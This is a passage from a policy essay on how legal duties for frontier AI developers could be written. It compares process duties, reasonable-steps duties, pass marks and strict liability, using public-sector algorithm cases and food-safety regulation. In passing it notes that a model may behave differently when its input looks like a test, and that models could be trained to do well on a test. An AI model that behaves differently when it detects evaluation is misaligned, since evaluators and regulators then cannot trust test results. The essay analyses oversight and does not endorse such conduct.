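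METR's review addressed a harder question than an Illinois audit would. An auditor who checks whether Anthropic does what its framework describes might find both full compliance and weak monitoring. METR assessed whether Anthropic's conclusion about risk was justified, and the conclusion held up better than the reasons Anthropic gave for it. This is a single review of one section of one company's report, but it is the best evidence so far of how well a developer's self-assessment withstands outside review. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR see the withheld material.

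### Proposals that would take the decision away from the developer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but proposed stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training.

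The assessments and tests are process duties, though outside testers would make them harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. The power to block training is different, because a public official would decide what risk is acceptable. The waiting period is a process duty in form, since a company complies by waiting, regardless of what the model turns out to be like. But it would change how a company uses its model, and a regulator could check compliance from the dates in the company's records. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that an established company was seeking rules that suit it. Anthropic could afford compliance more easily than a small competitor, but the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs.

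The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closest to a pure outcome duty. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A company that built a forbidden system would break the law however thorough its safety work had been. The outcome the bill forbids is a capability, so the government could act before anyone was harmed.

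Such a ban depends on the definition of that capability and on tests that can detect it before a company finishes building the system. The magazine Reason argued in November that the list of precursor traits would criminalize the developers of today's AI. The bill has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, is a priority for the next Congress. That ban would also need a careful definition, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies.

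## How frontier AI safety duties could be written

The rulings on public sector algorithms suggest that the duties on frontier AI developers may change what developers publish more than they change the models. A public body can meet a duty to consider by improving its paperwork, and most of the duties on frontier developers are duties to consider, or close to it. Each step of this argument needs some qualification.

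### Testing the argument

There is good evidence that a body can meet a process duty only on paper. A minister closed the Independent Living Fund a second time after properly considering its recipients, and police chiefs restored a biased threshold after reading about the bias. But such a duty may still change what a body does. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but does not require them to carry out the plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) cites a study in which about 80% of surveyed facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans.

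Their explanation is that a firm may never have looked for ways to waste less. Once the law makes it look, it may find some that save money, and it will adopt those without being told to. If it finds only expensive safeguards that mostly benefit other people, it probably won't adopt them unless the law also requires it to.

Frontier AI duties in California and Europe require more than consideration. Their weakness is that developers can rewrite their own frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. Developers also added 173 commitments.

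Outsiders relying on developers' own accounts would have missed many of these changes. Where a developer published an account of a revision, it did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and it did not mention 30% at all. Google DeepMind, for example, once set a threshold at a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates. A later version dropped the number, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. AI models did much of Zhu's sorting under rules Zhu wrote, and no second person checked it independently. Weaker wording also does not prove that a developer became less careful in practice.

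Developers gain from some safeguards even when no law requires them, such as protecting a model from thieves or stopping it from deleting customers' files. They gain much less from delaying a release or turning away paying customers to protect strangers. Present laws will probably do some good where the company's interests and the public's overlap, and mostly produce documents where they conflict. Zhu found no sign that revisions became easier to follow after California's law took effect, but only three traced revisions before that date and five after it had published accounts.

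### Where the comparison with public bodies fails

Anyone with a sufficient interest can ask an English court to review a public body's decision. There is no such general check on a company's decision to release a model. Someone harmed by a model may sue for negligence, but objecting to the company's risk assessment is usually not enough. Companies may therefore find it easier than police forces do to comply only on paper.

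But a company's promises can count against it in a negligence case. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that developers who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards strengthen the case that those standards represent reasonable care. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a developer to promise less. Financial losses should also influence companies more than governments, because taxpayers paid for Robodebt, whereas a company's owners bear its losses until it runs out of money.

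The risk of a catastrophe is much harder to measure than discrimination. A benefit agency that wrongly flags too many people in one group does so thousands of times, and someone with access to the files can count the errors. A catastrophe may happen once or never, and the law has to prevent it. Ten years without one would not show that the risk is low. Even if the risk were 26% every year, there would be a 5% chance of no catastrophe in ten years. If a developer could breach its duty only by causing a catastrophe, a regulator could not enforce the duty until it was too late. An outcome duty for frontier AI therefore has to target something earlier, such as a test result or an agent that enters a computer system without permission.

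Laboratory tests may not predict what happens in use. Two tests of Essex Police's face matching software, which does only one thing, produced very different results. People use a frontier model for thousands of tasks and connect it to tools its developer never tried, and the model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) relies partly on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, but warns that the simulation does not directly estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

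### Three types of regulation

Coglianese and Lazer divide regulation into three types, based on whether it governs a firm's planning, its actions or its results.

| Type | What the law fixes | Example from food safety | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | The equipment or method | A required way of cooking meat | Firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable |
| Performance-based | The result | A limit on Salmonella in samples | The government can measure results cheaply |
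| Management-based | How the firm plans and checks its work | A plan that identifies hazards and controls them | Firms differ and results are hard to measure |

A performance standard is an outcome duty. Rules that require planning or a particular safeguard are process duties, but a safeguard rule is hard to satisfy with paperwork alone because an inspector can check whether the safeguard is there.

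American meat plants, for example, have had a management-based duty since the late 1990s. Each plant must work out where contamination could enter, set a limit at each point where it can control the hazard, monitor those points and correct any failures. The plant chooses the limits itself, much as a frontier developer chooses its thresholds. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

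Yet after the rules began, Salmonella in the meat became 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that the drop may have had other causes. But the department could at least tell whether meat was getting safer, because it tested the meat as well as reading the plans. Nobody has an equivalent measure of catastrophic risk from AI.

Frontier AI fits the management-based type fairly well, since its technology changes quickly and its worst results are hard to measure. One older example, the American rules on chemical accidents, covers more than 25,000 facilities, too many for a regulator to approve every plan in advance. Only twelve developers have published frontier safety frameworks, so a regulator could read them all before they took effect, but it would need staff able to judge them. Officials in the two largest meat inspection offices thought they would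 need up to five more years to review their plants' plans.

### The case for flexible duties and the case for fixed limits

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules to be the main approach. A standard test makes sense for a car's AI braking system because the purpose of brakes is clear, but it is much harder to write one for a general model. They would instead require companies to plan for harms, test, monitor and revise, with regulators or outside auditors checking their work. They accept narrow fixed rules where a danger is well understood, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks how to harm themselves.

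Another good reason to begin with flexible duties is that little is known yet about which rules work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a dilemma in which early rules may entrench ineffective policies and late ones may leave the public exposed. It defends California's law as a way to gather evidence for better rules, with government bodies checking what companies report. But the evidence will be poor if companies choose what to test and how to describe it.

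One argument for fixed limits is that competition can weaken the limits companies set for themselves. Anterola and colleagues point out that when companies' thresholds are not comparable, a company with loose ones can claim to be as careful as its rivals, which then face pressure to loosen theirs. Companies already treat hacking differently. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, Google DeepMind's describes the extra harm it could cause, and Anthropic dropped its hacking category in February 2026. One model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that company frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk.

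For hacking and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues would base a common minimum on expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose criminals try an attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, and a regulator could cap the $40 million a year that the model adds.

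The method is only as reliable as its inputs. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other inputs as illustrative. They found the evidence on biological weapons too weak to set any limit. For AI that automates AI research, they propose watching for a break in the trend of AI progress. A sensible law could therefore set a provisional limit for hacking now and rely on flexible duties for biology until there is better evidence. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers much broader duties, such as a principle that frontier AI systems should be "safe and secure". Paperwork would not excuse an unsafe system under that principle, but a developer could not know in advance what it had to do.

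### A duty to find out, and to publish

A strict duty to find out would make it unlawful to release a model without testing it for listed dangers. A developer could not use a contractor's secrecy about its methods as an excuse. *Bridges* supports this rule, because NEC's wish for secrecy did not excuse South Wales Police. The duty would also help companies that build products on someone else's model, since they could tell the supplier that the law requires them to get the test results.

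The main objection is that people avoid looking for problems they will have to fix. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a firm thinks an investigation has a 10% chance of revealing a $1 million saving, so it is worth $100,000 on average. Then a regulator gains the power to make firms fix what they find, and the firm sees a further 10% chance of discovering a hazard that would cost it $2 million. The investigation now loses $100,000 on average, so the firm would rather not investigate. A developer that must act on a bad result has the same reason to run easy tests. The duty would need minimum standards for the tests, or testers whom the developer did not choose.

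Developers would have to publish how many attempts the model made, what tools it had and how often it succeeded, so that outsiders could spot an easy test. Outsiders could not object to the police chiefs' choice of threshold because the test results were secret. Current reporting on AI models is weak. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that no developer's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Zhu would also require developers to list every material change to a framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

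Publishing test results is riskier for a frontier model than for a welfare score, because criminals could choose a model based on its hacking success rate alone. For the most dangerous abilities, the regulator should probably get the full results, and the public should be told only whether the model passed.

### Outside pass marks and a bar on loosening

Robodebt is the best support for having safety standards set outside the company. Centrelink lost because the law, not the agency, defined what counted as a debt. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies publish AI hazard levels within six months and the safeguards required at each level, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards.

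A bad pass mark could be worse than none, because one that is too lax would give dangerous models official approval, and developers may train their models to do well on the test. Courts may also strike the pass mark down. In 2001 an American appeal court held that the Department of Agriculture had exceeded its powers with its Salmonella limits for meat processors, because the tests partly measured contamination already on the meat when it arrived. AI developers could make a similar complaint about a test that counted dangerous information anyone can find online. Legislators would need to authorise pass marks expressly, and the tests should measure what the model adds to the information already available.

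A rule against loosening thresholds would be easier to enact, because it would not require agreement on a number. The developer would choose its own threshold and could tighten it at any time. But once a model had crossed or come close to the threshold, the developer could not raise it without approval from an outside body. Under a similar rule, the police chiefs would have needed outside approval before they restored the more biased setting in October 2024.

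But developers would expect this and write loose or vague thresholds from the start, because a strict one would be hard to take back. That would make frameworks worse. Some loosening is also justified, for example when a danger proves smaller than a test had indicated. The bar would therefore work best alongside a minimum set from outside, with a short deadline for the regulator to decide. Without a minimum, it would mostly penalise developers that had made strong promises.

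### Testing the system in use and suspending it automatically

A duty to test the deployed system would cover the model with the safeguards, tools and settings that customers get, and would apply again after any major change. Essex Police once took its threshold from tests of another company's software, which is an argument for such a duty. No developer can test every combination, because customers add their own tools and anyone can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are published. But a developer could test the most permissive version it offers, which for a published model means testing it without safeguards.

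Automatic suspension would stop a release or switch off a feature, without a court having to decide first, as soon as a test result crossed the limit or the developer missed a testing deadline. The closest precedent is SyRI, which could not run without its legal basis.

False alarms are the biggest problem. If a developer runs 20 separate safety tests on a safe model and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Switching off a model that hospitals or banks depend on could also do harm. A better design would require developers to repeat the failed test quickly, hold back new releases in the meantime and, for models already in use, switch off only the dangerous feature.

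### Letting outsiders sue

Only the Attorney General can enforce California's frontier AI law, whereas nearly every ruling in the older public sector cases was possible because someone outside government could bring a claim.

Legislators could let campaign groups ask a court to order a developer to follow its framework or publish a missing test result, without letting them claim damages. The group might first have to give the Attorney General 60 days to act. These lawsuits could cause delay, as in American environmental law, and a competitor could fund one to hold up a rival's release. Limiting claims to clear failures, such as a test the developer never ran, would reduce this danger and spare judges from having to decide whether a complicated test was good enough. In American federal courts, claimants would also have to show a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult when the harm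 is a risk to everyone.

### Strict liability with insurance

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every precaution. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes strict liability for frontier developers, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for catastrophic harm, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

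The insurance matters because a disaster could cost more than the developer owns. Suppose a developer has $20 billion, and there is a 1% chance each year that its model causes a $200 billion disaster. A safeguard costing $500 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard is worth $1 billion a year to society, but the owners will not buy it because they can lose only $20 billion, which makes it worth $100 million a year to them. Insurance helps if the premium falls when the developer adds the safeguard. In this example, the insurer would have to cover $100 billion before the saving on the premium matched the cost of the safeguard.

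Insurers probably would not sell that much cover. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, calls for government measures to build an AI insurance market. Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, accepts that insurers sometimes underprice risk or settle for box-ticking. Trout thinks they do best with rare, severe accidents, and recommends a narrow insurance requirement that would lead to one specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

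Dattani and colleagues say in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) that a mutual insurer could enforce standards and have its members review each other's incidents. Pricing rare AI disasters would be difficult, but Carpenter points out in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026) that the US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks.

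The US administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt this law is strong enough, and that few precedents show whether the developer or the user should pay. *Acting with AI* (2026) explains one reason: courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the injury, and sometimes neither the developer nor the user could have foreseen how an AI agent would cause it. Making only the developer strictly liable would avoid both problems, though users might then take less care.

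Dean Ball proposes nearly the opposite in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers that joined a private oversight scheme would get protection from negligence and similar claims over what users do with their models. That would replace a duty about harm with a duty to satisfy an overseer, and the strength of that duty would depend on how demanding the overseer was.

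Robodebt offers some support for strict liability, since people got their money back without proving that any official had been careless. The strongest objection is that compensation can come too late, as it did for many of them, and that no payment could make up for a pandemic.

### One positive test under three duties

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes a simulated attack on a company network in more than 20% of attempts. A new model succeeds in 26 of 100 attempts. The developer has a filter that reduces the number of successes to seven, but it also wrongly refuses one in 50 legitimate requests from security engineers. A rival will release a similar model next month.

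Under a duty to consider, the directors meet and study the result. With only 100 attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 35%, so they can honestly record that it might be below the threshold. They note that the rival will release its model anyway and that customers dislike the filter. They raise the threshold to 30%, publish their reasons and release the model without the filter. The developer now has a longer risk assessment and a new framework, but the model still succeeds in about a quarter of attempts. The directors have complied with the duty if they considered the matter seriously.

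Under a reasonable-steps duty, a regulator or judge would ask what the developer could have done, and the quality of the meeting would hardly matter. The filter was ready, cost little and stopped nearly three-quarters of the successful attacks, so releasing the model without it would almost certainly be a breach. The developer would have a stronger case against a further step, such as selling the model's hacking features only to verified security firms, which might cost far more for a smaller gain. If the regulator accepted that argument, the developer could lawfully release the filtered model, though seven in 100 attacks would still succeed.

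Suppose the law sets a pass mark and forbids the release of any system that succeeds in more than 10% of attempts on an official test. The unfiltered model fails, whatever the directors wrote. The filtered model succeeded in seven of 100 attempts, so it seems to pass, but its true success rate could be as high as 14%. Legislators would have to decide whether the measured rate or this upper limit must be below 10%. If they chose the upper limit, the developer would need about 500 attempts, with the same success rate, to show that the model passes. The pass mark might also block a harmless model, because real companies have security staff who notice attacks and respond.

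Three months after the release, customers connect the filtered model to a new scanning tool, and a repeat test finds a success rate of 15%. Under the duty to consider, the directors hold another meeting. Under the reasonable-steps duty, they have to look for another safeguard. Under the pass mark, the developer is in breach immediately, and if the law provides for automatic suspension, the developer must block the scanning tool until the rate falls.

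Strict liability would leave the developer free to release even the unfiltered model. The developer would add the filter only if it expected the filter to save more in compensation or premiums than it cost in lost sales. If a criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, at a cost of $30 million, and investigators couldn't establish which company's model it was, the hospital would get no compensation.
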